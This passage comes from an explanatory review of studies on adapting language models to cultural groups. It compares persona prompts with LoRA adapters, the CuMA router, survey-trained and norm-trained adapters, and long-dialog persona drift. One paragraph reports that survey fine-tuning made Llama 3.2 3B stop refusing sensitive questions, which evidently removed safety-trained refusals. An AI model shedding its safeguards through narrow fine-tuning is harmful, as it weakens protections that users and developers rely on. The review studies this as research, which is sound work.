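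Bielik's improved score of 0.289 is still poor. If the 63% of that group who don't answer 10 were spread evenly from 1 to 9, picking answers at random would do better, scoring 0.15 (lower is better).

The adapter also moved Bielik further from 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, which were outside the training data, and closer to 20 of the 23 Slovak ones. Because these changes partly offset each other, the average distance across all 58 groups outside the training data rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant. Slovaks rate God's importance at 6.4 on average, close to the American 6.7, so higher ratings brought Bielik closer to them too, but the Chinese average is 2.8. For Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the distance more than tripled, to 0.439. Bielik's five worst-matched groups had all been American before training, and afterwards they were all Chinese people aged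 50 or over.

An operator could avoid this harm by loading the adapter only for American users. The results for the 12 other American groups matter more to a community with its own adapter. They improved for six groups and got worse for six, so training on five groups of Americans did not bring the model closer to Americans in general.

The persona prompt stayed in place throughout, so the experiment compares the prompt alone with the prompt plus an adapter. It shows what training adds to prompting for these groups, but not how well the adapter would work without the prompt.

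### Why one adapter might settle on an average

Bielik's training pairs did not penalise changes to other groups' answers. Sun and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, training on many groups at once, creates a different problem. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely. If a devout group's answers push a weight up and a secular group's answers push it down, the adjustments partly cancel. The model may then drift toward the average, a problem Sun and colleagues call "mean collapse".

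They support the argument with a theorem. Suppose that two groups make up shares π₁ and π₂ of the training data, and that their answers cluster around μ₁ and μ₂. Suppose also that the model can represent answers only as a single bell curve centred on μ. Training makes the observed answers as probable as possible, which for a bell curve means minimising the average squared distance between μ and the answers. The minimum is at

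μ = π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂

If half the respondents cluster around 2 on a ten-point scale and half around 9, the curve centres on 5.5, where almost nobody is. For two equal clusters δ points apart, each with a standard deviation of one point, real answers are about 2·exp(−δ²/8) times as common at the midpoint as at either peak. In this example δ = 7, so the ratio is about 0.4%.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that one adapter must average its groups. The proof represents the model as a single bell curve, whereas a language model can put half its probability on 2 and half on 9. If the prompt states the user's group, the model can also produce one distribution for Thai Buddhists and another for secular Swedes. The bell curve in the proof cannot vary by group. Sun and colleagues describe it as a simplified stand-in, and their own training examples for survey questions include the respondent's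 profile.

Mean collapse could still happen in practice, since an adapter has few weights and conflicting adjustments may be hard to keep apart. Sun and colleagues' evidence for this is mixed. Models with a single set of trained weights gave flatter distributions over the answer options than their system did, which they interpreted as a sign of collapse. However, a model that correctly represents a divided group should also give a flat distribution.

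### Choosing among eight adapters

Their system, CuMA, which they presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, keeps eight LoRA adapters and uses two of them for each token. Software first writes the user's profile as a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A small separate model converts the sentence into 1,024 numbers, with similar profiles getting similar numbers. A trained network called a router combines these numbers with h, the numbers that the layer is processing, and gives each adapter a score. The two best scores become weights, g₁ and g₂, that add up to one. The layer then computes

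h′ = W₀h + g₁B₁A₁h + g₂B₂A₂h

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. This is ordinary LoRA with two added paths, chosen based on both the text and who is asking.

Training adjusts the router and the eight adapters together, without anyone assigning an adapter to a country, and includes a small penalty for relying on only a few adapters. When Sun and colleagues plotted the router's choices for 65 countries, the choices were similar among Confucian countries and among African-Islamic ones. Different demographic groups shared 76% of their adapters on school mathematics problems but only 18% on questions about values.

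The main test used 500,000 individual answers to World Values Survey questions, ten elevenths for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy in the table is the share of test answers that the model predicted correctly. It can't reach 100%, because people with the same profile disagree. The persona prompt stated the respondent's profile, and the three examples came from people in the same country or a similar group.

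| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, distance | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona, no training | 32.4% | 0.397 | 31.7% | 0.385 |
| Persona prompt | 37.1% | 0.311 | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| Prompt with three examples | 27.5% | 0.251 | 28.1% | 0.230 |
| One LoRA adapter | 34.3% | 0.254 | 40.1% | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning (all weights) | 45.3% | 0.221 | 45.5% | 0.223 |
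| CuMA | 50.5% | 0.187 | 50.6% | 0.188 |

CuMA and full fine-tuning clearly beat every prompt, but a single ordinary adapter did not. On Llama, the adapter had a smaller distance than the persona prompt but predicted fewer answers correctly. On both models, putting three examples in the prompt gave a slightly smaller distance than training an adapter on about 450,000 answers. However, the models predicted fewer answers correctly with those examples than with no persona at all, so distance alone would overstate how well the examples worked.

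CuMA's lead over the single adapter is partly due to size, since it trains about 11 times as many weights. Sun and colleagues also tested HydraLoRA, an existing system that combines several adapters but chooses among them without using the user's profile. It reached 46.5% on Llama and 45.4% on Qwen. Using several adapters instead of one therefore accounts for about three quarters of CuMA's accuracy gain over the single adapter on Llama, and half of it on Qwen. Routing by user profile seems to help beyond the effect of size, because a smaller version of CuMA, with fewer trained weights than HydraLoRA, still scored about 49% on both models.

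Keeping the adapters strictly separate mattered less than the theory suggests. When Sun and colleagues let all eight adapters contribute to every answer, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 48.1%, still well above the 40.1% it reached with a single adapter. The blend still took the user's profile into account, so groups may still conflict, but the small drop makes a general collapse to the average look unlikely.

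CuMA also depends heavily on the prompt. Removing the profile from the router lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing it from the prompt lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. The routing adds some delay. With the smaller version of CuMA, the first token took 125 milliseconds to appear, compared with 46 for a single adapter. The system also needs personal details such as the user's religion and age, which people may not want to disclose.

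CuMA's most encouraging result is that its accuracy fell only 2.5 points, to 48.1%, on profiles missing from the training data. The single adapter dropped from 40.1% to 32.4%, roughly what Qwen scores with no persona and no training. These profiles were new combinations of traits such as age, sex and education in countries that the training data covered, so the test provides little evidence of how either method would perform on a country absent from that data.

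### Who gains from training

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested models on new combinations of traits within one country, Singapore. They grouped 2,012 respondents to a 214-question survey by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, keeping groups of at least 30 people. They trained seven downloadable models, with up to about 8 billion weights, on the most common answers of 50 groups, such as Buddhists or Malay men. They then tested the models on 48 other groups, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 55 to 64. A persona prompt named the group each time.

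Training raised the seven models' average accuracy from 45.0% to 62.4%. The gains ranged from 2.9 points for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 36.4 points for Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asia that had started with the lowest score. GPT-4.1, which was stronger than any of the seven before training but is not among the newest models, scored 57.4% with the prompt alone.

The test sorted the same people into new groups and used the same questions as the training data. A Chinese Buddhist's answers, for example, had already counted towards the most common answers of both Chinese people and Buddhists in the training data. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group favoured the same option. A model could therefore do well by learning the most popular answer in Singapore to each question. Comparing the trained models with a list of those answers would show how much the models had learned about the differences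 between groups.

Before training, the models matched young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans best. Training helped every group on average across the seven models, whereas Bielik's adapter had pulled the model away from most Chinese groups. Training on all sections of a society rather than a few may explain the difference. But among groups defined by age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 had the second-lowest accuracy before training and gained the least, 15.5 points.

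Whether training widened the gaps between groups depends on the measure. Tan and colleagues express each gap as a share of the larger score:

gap = (largest − smallest) / largest

The average gap in accuracy narrowed from 0.240 to 0.179, but the gap in an error score that counts how far a wrong answer is from the right one widened from 0.280 to about 0.336.

This can happen even when every group improves. For example, the error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 for Malays aged 55 to 64, and from 0.239 to 0.145 for Chinese people aged 25 to 34. The gap between the two groups shrank slightly, from 0.074 to 0.070, but it grew from 24% to 33% of the larger error, so the older Malays fell further behind in relative terms. A developer who reports only average accuracy would miss this growth in the relative gap.

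Another side effect of training was that Meta's Llama 3.2 3B stopped refusing to answer test questions. Before training, it had refused about 5% of them, mostly on sensitive subjects such as homosexuality, abortion and whether a man may beat his wife. A model has to answer such questions to predict a group's views, but refusals of this kind probably come from the developers' safety training, and an adapter trained on survey answers can evidently stop them.

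### How many answers training needs

Tan and colleagues, like Czolgowski and Iyasele, trained on each group's most common answer. This choice affects what a model can learn. Suppose that six of ten people choose A and four choose B. Training on the most common answer minimises −log q(A), where q(A) is the probability that the model gives to A, and the minimum is at q(A) = 1. Training on all ten individual answers minimises

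−0.6 log q(A) − 0.4 log q(B)

which is smallest when q(A) = 0.6 and q(B) = 0.4. Training on the most common answer thus teaches the model to ignore the minority, while individual answers teach it the split.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained LoRA adapters for four models with 2 to 4 billion weights on individual survey answers, and varied how many answers they used. The answers came from the World Values Survey and two American surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. The prompt described a demographic group by traits such as age, sex and education, and the model had to pick an option.

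They measured variety by the chance that two people, or two runs of the model, give the same answer:

C = the sum of the squared probabilities of the options

In the example above, C for the people is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always answers A has C = 1, so the ratio of its C to the people's is 1.92. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the people's.

Before training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much too uniform. With more than about 3,000 training answers, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller training sets sometimes made the ratio worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started close to 1, but on the General Social Survey it rose to 2.2 with a small training set and fell again with larger ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele's adapters had only 1,003 and 1,180 training pairs. Their data was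 of a different kind, so the comparison is loose, but too little data may partly explain Qwen's failure.

The figure of 3,000 is easy to misread, because having the right amount of variety is not the same as having the right values. A model that gives A 40% and B 60% has the same C as the people in the example, with the majority reversed. Skobelev and colleagues prove a relationship that runs in one direction only:

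|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than their true distribution would. If the model's distribution is nearly right, its variety must be nearly right too, but its variety can be right even when its distribution is wrong. Before any training, Qwen3.5-2B's answers had about the right variety but were typically at least 0.32 from the real ones in total variation distance.

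Matching the distribution took far more data. The typical distance kept falling as the training sets grew, reaching 0.06 to 0.11 with the full sets of 1.5 to 4.7 million answers. Those figures compare the models with all respondents, including those used for training. For respondents not used to train the models or monitor the training, the distance was 0.19 to 0.28. Some of that distance is noise, because a group's real distribution on a question was sometimes based on as few as five people.

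These results are also relevant to mean collapse. Each adapter covered an entire survey with hundreds of groups, and the prompt specified which group to represent. When trained on enough individual answers, a single ordinary adapter came close to most groups' answer distributions without a router.

A community that wants its own adapter might plan to collect at least 3,000 answers, for example by asking 60 members 50 questions each. But Skobelev and colleagues drew their answers from many groups and questions, so a single congregation or diaspora could need quite a different number.

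### What a better survey score shows

The four studies differ in what the models learned from and in what was new to them in the test.

| Study | Each training answer is | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | A group's most common answer | The question |
| Sun and colleagues | One person's answer | Individual answers and, in a separate test, combinations of traits |
| Tan and colleagues | A group's most common answer | Combinations of traits |
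| Skobelev and colleagues | One person's answer | Respondents, in a separate test |

The large and consistent gains come from tests that repeat questions from the training data. These tests show that an adapter can store how a population answers particular questions and, to some extent, predict how people with a new combination of traits would answer them. That ability is useful for estimating survey results for small groups. Only Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether training on some values improves answers about others. They tested this with one question, and the method worked for one of their two models.

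All four studies normally used adapters and prompts together, so they don't directly compare the two. The closest test of adapters alone is a version of CuMA that left the profile out of the prompt, although its router still received the profile. On Qwen, this version reached 44.3% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for the untrained model with a persona prompt. But its predicted distributions were slightly further from the real ones, at a distance of 0.306 compared with 0.286. An adapter without a persona prompt may therefore be better than a persona prompt at predicting the most likely answer, but worse at predicting the spread of opinion.

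The trained models in Sun and colleagues' test had also learned from hundreds of thousands of survey answers, while the prompts contained a profile or three examples. A fairer comparison would put a summary of the same survey results into the prompt. Current models can read very long prompts, so a community with survey data could try this before training anything. If a question was in the survey, the model would only need to look up the answer in the prompt.

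People rarely ask chatbots for advice in the form of a survey question. Researchers have tried survey-trained adapters on a few other tasks, such as recognising offensive language. Tan and colleagues kept the survey questions but asked their models to explain their views in prose, still in the role of a group member such as a Malay woman. Another model compared each reply with one from GPT-4.1 and judged which better fitted the group's most common answer. Training had raised accuracy on the numbered options by 17 points, but raised the models' win rate in these comparisons by only about 2 points.

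## Whether the shift carries over to tasks other than surveys

A community may want its adapted model to moderate a forum, complete a text or give advice. Researchers have tested adapters on several such tasks, and the results depend mostly on how closely the training material resembled the task.

### From survey answers to offensive posts

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on survey answers and then tested the models on recognising offensive text. Cultures differ over what is offensive, so a model that had learned a culture's values should classify posts from that culture more accurately.

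Adilazuarda and colleagues trained ten LoRA adapters of rank 64 using the method from CultureLLM, which Cheng Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. CultureLLM takes a culture's average answers to World Values Survey questions, adds reworded versions of the questions and trains a separate model on the result for each culture. Each of the ten adapters covered one language and one or two countries, for example Arabic with Iraq and Jordan, or Spanish with Argentina and Mexico.

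The test used 68,607 texts from 59 existing collections, which human annotators had labelled for offence, hate speech, threats and similar problems. A few of the collections concern spam, where cultural values should matter little. The researchers scored the models with F1, which for a yes-or-no task is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of texts the model calls offensive that the annotators also called offensive. R is the share of the annotators' offensive texts that the model finds. If P is 40% and R is 25%, the score is 31 out of 100.

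| Model | F1, no training | F1, own culture's adapter | Invalid replies, no training | Invalid replies, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained-only | 23.77 | 27.21 | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.00 | 27.98 | 21% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 40.43 | 39.22 | 12–13% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 49.13 | 48.49 | 7–9% | 0% |

The pretrained-only Llama gained 3.4 points, with the largest gains on Turkish and Korean texts. All three instruction-tuned models got slightly worse. More than half of the instruction-tuned Llama's loss came from the Spanish texts, where its score fell from 39.1 to 25.9.

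Invalid replies explain much of this pattern. The models often repeated the question or the post instead of giving a verdict. A model that fails to answer a fifth of the time will miss about a fifth of the offensive posts, however good its judgement is. The survey material consists of short questions followed by short answers, so models trained on it learned to reply in the expected form. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training made the models better at following instructions, but not necessarily at understanding cultural values. The results for the three instruction-tuned models support this reading. These models gave far fewer invalid replies after training but still scored lower, so their verdicts probably got worse.

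It is also unclear whether the adapters were compared with cultural prompting. The paper gives an example prompt that tells the model it is a chatbot from a particular country, but the full list of prompts in its appendix names no country. The scores without training may therefore come from plain questions.

### Whether each culture's own adapter does best

If the adapters had learned ten different cultures, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean texts, the Greek adapter on Greek texts and so on. Adilazuarda and colleagues turned this idea into a distinctiveness score. They tested every adapter on every culture's texts and computed

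D = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter ÷ best score of any adapter)

The score is 1 if each culture's adapter does best on that culture's texts. The survey-trained adapters for the instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76. The Spanish adapter did best on eight of the ten sets of texts, including the Arabic, Bengali and Greek ones. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter's score was 42% of the Spanish adapter's.

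A high D is harder to interpret than a low one, because ten identical adapters would tie for best everywhere and score 1. Qwen's survey-trained adapters scored 0.92, but they left its average F1 almost unchanged, so they may have differed little from one another.

The researchers also trained a single adapter on the survey answers of all ten cultures. On the instruction-tuned Llama, it reached an average F1 of 34.57, compared with 27.98 for the separate adapters and 30.00 for the untrained model. It beat the separate adapters on every culture except Greek. On the pretrained-only Llama, the two approaches scored about the same. The pooled adapter had about ten times as much training material, which may be why it did better. But if Korean survey answers helped with Korean posts because they were Korean, mixing in nine other cultures should have lowered the score somewhat.

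### Adding written norms

Survey answers contain little about how people behave, so Adilazuarda and colleagues added Wikipedia articles about each culture to the training material, along with NormAd, a collection of etiquette rules illustrated by short stories. According to one entry on Egypt, showing the sole of a shoe is impolite. In a British story, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting and asks when she should leave. The question is whether her behaviour is socially acceptable.

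They also used MMLU, a set of exam questions on mathematics, biology, chemistry and other subjects, to test whether cultural training had damaged the models' general knowledge. All the figures in the table are F1 scores for instruction-tuned models.

| Training material | Llama, offensive text | Llama, knowledge | Gemma, offensive text | Gemma, knowledge | Qwen, offensive text | Qwen, knowledge |
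|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29.6 | 42.8 | 39.2 | 45.3 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Norms | 38.4 | 19.6 | 37.1 | 8.1 | 48.3 | 65.6 |
| Survey and norms | 40.9 | 50.4 | 40.0 | 55.2 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Survey, norms and Wikipedia | 38.2 | 52.6 | 37.9 | 64.9 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

(The survey-only scores for offensive text differ slightly from those in the previous table for Llama and Qwen, because the paper reports two averages.)

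Adding norms to the survey answers raised Llama's score on offensive text from 29.6 to 40.9 but barely changed the other two models' scores. Gemma scored 40.0 and Qwen 47.7, both slightly below their scores with no training.

The distinctiveness score also rose, from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama and by 0.02 for the other two models. Adilazuarda and colleagues take this as a sign that written norms keep cultures more distinct than survey answers do. Their detailed results for Llama are less encouraging. When trained on survey answers alone, only the Chinese and Spanish adapters scored best on their own cultures' texts. With norms added, only the Spanish adapter did. The Chinese adapter fell to 75% of the best score on Chinese texts, while the other eight moved closer to the best score on their own cultures' texts without reaching it.

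Adding Wikipedia articles to the survey answers slightly lowered the distinctiveness score for Gemma and Qwen. This may be partly because some articles covered a different country from the one the adapter was meant to represent. The researchers used an article on the culture of Portugal for the Portuguese adapter, which was meant to represent Brazil. They used one on the culture of England for the United States, and one on the culture of Spain for Argentina and Mexico.

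The drop in general knowledge scores after training on norms alone mostly reflects the form of the replies. Llama gave an invalid answer to 72% of the exam questions and Gemma to 83%. Adding the survey material, which has a question-and-answer layout, brought both figures down to zero. Training on survey answers alone lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's average from 45.4 to 42.8 and the pretrained-only Llama's from 35.1 to 33.6. The pretrained-only model's scores across the ten adapters ranged from 19.7 with the Turkish one to 48.7 with the Bengali one. Training on the same questionnaire could hardly have changed its knowledge of subjects like chemistry that much, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models still knew.

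### Training on the behaviour itself

In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters directly on the behaviour they wanted, working with names, foods, drinks, places, authors and sports teams. These are cultural associations rather than values, but they raise the same question of when a model should lean toward a culture.

The training material pairs sentences that contain a cultural cue with sentences that don't. Given the cue "A representative Korean dessert drink", the model should prefer *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, to espresso. It should prefer neither when the sentence has no cue, as in "Alone at home, drinking". Native speakers had already sorted the sentences this way for two existing test sets, CAMeL for Arabic and Camellia for nine Asian languages.

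To compare two possible endings, Lee and colleagues compute a score for each:

s = log P(ending, given the sentence) − log P(ending, with no sentence)

The second term comes from the untrained model and removes the advantage of common words. Suppose a sentence makes *sikhye* 50 times as likely as it would be without it, and espresso 100 times as likely. Espresso then gets the higher score, whichever word is more common overall.

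The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western ending scores higher than the local one. It should be close to 0 when the sentence contains a cue to the local culture and close to 50 when it doesn't.

Each training step uses the same two endings in both kinds of sentence. Let g be the local ending's score minus the Western one's. With a cue, the penalty is

−log σ(g), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

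With a cue, the penalty is 3.05 when g is −3, 0.69 when g is 0 and 0.05 when g is 3, so training makes the model favour the local ending. Without a cue, the penalty is proportional to g², so it is smallest when the model favours neither ending. A further penalty discourages large changes to the model's original preferences in sentences without a cue. The adapter has to respond to the cue, because both sentences have the same endings and favouring *sikhye* in both would be penalised in the one without a cue.

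Lee and colleagues compared these adapters with two cultural prompts. The first told the model it was a person with, say, a Korean cultural background. The second also told it to think about how that culture differs from Western cultures. All the figures are averages over ten languages. The test sentences and endings did not appear in the training material.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, with cue | Llama 3.1 8B, no cue | Qwen3-8B, with cue | Qwen3-8B, no cue |
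|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.4 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Cultural prompt | 36.2 | 40.5 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Prompt with comparison | 36.9 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 43.4 |
| One adapter per language | 15.2 | 50.3 | 24.9 | 50.7 |
| One adapter for all ten languages | 17.2 | 56.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Target | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The adapters cut Llama's bias score from 36.4 to 15.2, while both prompts left it near 36. This Llama was only pretrained, but the prompts failed just as clearly on the instruction-tuned Qwen.

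The comparison puts prompting at somewhat of a disadvantage, because each sentence with a cue already points to the culture and a prompt that names it again adds little information. A prompt that listed local drinks or gave a few completed examples might have worked better. In sentences without a cue, both prompts moved the models slightly toward local endings. Lee and colleagues treat this as an error, but a user who has told a model to act as a Korean might consider it reasonable.

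The gains also varied between languages and models. Llama's bias score fell from 47.0 to 3.6 for Korean but only from 44.1 to 30.3 for Gujarati. Gemma 3, the largest model at 12 billion weights, improved less than Llama in most languages.

The adapters closely followed their training objective. When Lee and colleagues removed the penalty for sentences without a cue, Llama's bias score stayed low with a cue, at 13.4, but fell to 37.0 without one. The adapter then favoured local endings with or without a cue.

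They also checked which of the two endings had changed in probability. In sentences with a cue, the log-probability of the local ending rose by only 0.21 on average, while that of the Western ending fell by 6.87. A typical Western ending therefore became nearly a thousand times less likely (e^6.87 is about 960), while local endings such as *sikhye* became only slightly more likely. The adapter had learned to rule out espresso when the context is Korean, but had learned little about what Koreans drink.

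### What the pooled adapters have in common

In sentences with a cue, the adapter trained on all ten languages achieved 91% of the improvement that the separate adapters made. In sentences without a cue, it overshot the target of 50, reaching 56.2. Lee and colleagues attribute about half of this to training settings that suited some languages better than others, and think interference between languages may explain the rest.

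This is a mild drawback compared with the collapse toward an average that CuMA warns about. But this task doesn't really set the ten languages against each other, because each item pairs a local ending with a Western one and the sentence indicates which culture is meant. A single rule therefore works for all ten. Serving two communities that disagree about divorce would be a harder test.

Adilazuarda and colleagues also found that one pooled adapter did at least as well as ten separate ones. In both experiments, the task an adapter was trained on explains more of the result than the culture it was labeled with. Survey training taught models to reply in the expected form, and with separate adapters, the average score rose only for the Llama model that had no training beyond pretraining. Sentence training taught models to reject endings that clash with a cue, even when the drinks and names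 had not appeared in training. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the effect extends to open-ended writing.

Lee and colleagues' results on general knowledge are also much steadier. Across 50 trained versions of Llama, the average MMLU score was 65.22%, compared with 65.34% before training, and the largest drop on any of five standard tests was 0.38 points. The same pretrained-only model scored only 35 before any training when Adilazuarda and colleagues tested it. Lee and colleagues placed five solved examples before each exam question to show the model how to answer, so their figures probably reflect its knowledge better. They also changed the weights in steps one twentieth the size of those Adilazuarda and colleagues used. A cultural adapter evidently need not damage general knowledge, although careless training or a mismatched answer format can make it appear to.

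### Changing what a model allows and removes

A community that runs a forum may want a model to apply the forum's rules about acceptable posts. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), who all work at eBay, tested this kind of change using the content policies of an imagined online platform rather than those of a real community.

They first asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to mark 500 health claims and 500 social media posts as REMOVE or ALLOW, with no policy to follow. They then wrote a more permissive and a stricter policy for each subject. For the permissive policy, they measured the share of items a model had removed that it now allowed. For the stricter policy, they measured the share of items it had allowed that it now removed. They call this share the override success rate and the remainder "alignment inertia", the persistence of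 what the model learned earlier.

The model received each policy either in a system prompt or through a LoRA adapter trained on examples labelled according to the policy. Most adapters were trained on 1,500 examples, but the three marked with an asterisk had only 515 to 527 each because there weren't enough health claims.

| Model and policy | System prompt | Adapter | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
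| Llama, health claims, permissive | 69.4% | 33.1%* | unknown |
| Llama, health claims, stricter | 10.2% | 45.2% | unknown |
| Llama, hate speech, permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama, hate speech, stricter | 48.0% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral, health claims, permissive | 80.0% | 59.0%* | unknown |
| Mistral, health claims, stricter | 67.4% | 49.5%* | unknown |
| Mistral, hate speech, permissive | 73.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
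| Mistral, hate speech, stricter | 58.1% | 11.6% | 16.3% |

On the researchers' measure, the adapter beat the prompt in two of Llama's four conditions and in none of Mistral's. They conclude that fine-tuning does not reliably overcome a model's earlier training and sometimes makes the model harder to shift.

But the measure treats every unchanged decision as a failure, even when the policy agrees with the model's original decision. The stricter policy on hate speech still allows posts that are neither hateful nor offensive, and the adapter's training labels marked such posts ALLOW. Llama had originally allowed 127 posts. The percentages Barreto and colleagues give for each type of post imply that 99 of these posts were inoffensive. The system prompt made Llama remove 37 of the 99, and the adapter made it remove 5. Of the 28 hateful or offensive posts, Llama removed 24 with the prompt and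 22 with the adapter. Llama's decisions therefore matched the policy's labels on 116 of the 127 posts with the adapter and only 86 with the prompt, although the prompt's override score is more than twice the adapter's.

For all the hate-speech tests, the last column of the table shows the score of a model that followed the policy's labels exactly, calculated from the number of posts of each type. In all four tests, the adapter came closer to this score than the prompt did. This suggests that the adapters roughly learned the policy from their labels, although a matching total doesn't prove that every individual decision was right. With the prompt, Mistral overshot in the permissive test partly because it allowed 82 of the 149 hate-speech posts it had previously removed. The policy would still remove all of them.

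The health results are harder to judge. The labels for the permissive adapters leaned heavily toward REMOVE, which would have worked against the policy. Under the stricter policy, the adapter raised Llama's removal rate from 10% to 45%, but the published figures don't show whether the extra removals were false claims or true ones. The system prompt clearly failed with Llama. Of the false health claims that Llama had let stand, it removed only 17% when told to be strict, while Mistral removed 83%.

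Adilazuarda and colleagues trained adapters on survey opinions about family, religion and politics and saw no gain in any instruction-tuned model. Barreto and colleagues trained on labelled posts, and the models' decisions moved to about where the labels would put them. Both experiments include judgements about offensive posts, so a community that wants its forum rules applied would probably do better to label a thousand or so real posts than to survey its members' values.

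### Why survey values may not reach concrete decisions

Part of the difficulty lies with people rather than models. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in values questionnaires and respond to concrete situations. For each situation, participants picked the values that mattered most, ranked them and wrote an answer. The resulting dataset, Re³Culture, contains 6,402 such responses.

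The researchers then tested whether participants' questionnaire answers predicted these rankings. They took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently in a situation and checked whether that person's questionnaire answers put them in the same order. They did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mismatch may come from mistakes by the language model that sorted participants' own wording into the questionnaire's ten categories. Even so, people's general values seem to be a weak guide to what they will prioritize in a given situation.

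Priorities also changed with the topic. In questions about law and justice, participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction (0.201 to 0.153, with the weights of all values adding up to 1). In questions about personal life choices, they gave more weight to self-direction (0.361 to 0.115). An adapter trained on survey answers has to learn from a general profile that leaves out these reversals.

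People can also give the same answer for different reasons. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant was concerned with accuracy, and the Chinese participant with social harm and public order. Training data containing only their shared answer would not show a model that the two might disagree about, for example, a true report that could cause a panic.

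Yao and colleagues also tested models already adapted to these cultures. They trained 22 country-specific adapters for Qwen3.5-27B, using six sources that included World Values Survey answers, model replies that people had rated highly, and CultureLLM's material. They added five models built in or for the region, including LLM-jp from Japan, EXAONE from South Korea and SEA-LION from Singapore. All the models answered the questionnaires and responded to the situations, with and without a prompt describing a member of the culture.

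The prompt brought general, regional and adapted models closer to the community, so it still helped models that had been trained on a country's material. None of the three kinds of model came as close as a random sample of the community's members, even when the sample contained only a fifth of the participants.

The models' answers also varied less between demographic groups than people's did. They matched the answers of adults under 45 better than those of older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. The training data may partly explain this for the adapters trained on survey answers, since Yao and colleagues kept only each country's most common answer.

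In nearly every culture, the models were closer to what participants believed their community valued than to what the participants valued themselves. The two can differ. One Singaporean, asked whether people should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight, ranked modesty first for the community but left it out of the personal ranking, which put rewarding competence first. A community that wants a model to reflect its members' own priorities would have to collect them separately from members' beliefs about the community, and do so for each situation.

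## Whether an instructed persona holds through a long conversation

In most of the tests described so far, the model gets its question at the start of a conversation. In ordinary use, somebody might ask a chatbot for a recipe, then for help with a letter, then for advice about a daughter's wedding. By then, many pages of text separate the community's instructions from the question. If the instructions now have little effect, the advice will be close to what the model would have given without them.

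### Early evidence from paired chatbots

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be very joyful. They wrote 100 such prompts, each with a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French. After eight rounds (a round is one message from each copy), they returned to each round, replaced the message at that point with the test question and scored the answer.

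In 200 conversations between two copies of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, each copy followed its own prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could pick up only from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The prompts mostly concerned format, language, facts and character, but the result suggests that a model speaking for a community might lose its own outlook and take on that of the person it is talking to.

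Li and colleagues think that fading attention is the cause. When a model computes a new token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and these attention weights add up to one. If a model weighted all tokens equally, a system prompt of s tokens in a text of t tokens would receive the share

π = s / t

If attention were spread evenly across the text, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it in a text of 1,000 tokens and 2.5% in a text of 4,000. In a smaller version of Llama 2, the prompt's measured share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues' geometric explanation is that the model's own words stay within a narrow region of its internal space, whereas another speaker's words can fall outside it and widen the range of things the model might say next.

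The evidence for this cause is thin. The published curves come from 12 conversations and only one of the model's many attention heads (the components that assign these weights). They show only that attention and obedience fell together. The researchers also devised a method that boosts attention to the prompt while the model runs, and it gave a better trade-off between stability and general performance than repeating the prompt did. That fits their hypothesis, but boosting attention to an instruction might improve obedience even if something else had weakened it.

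### Back toward the model with no persona

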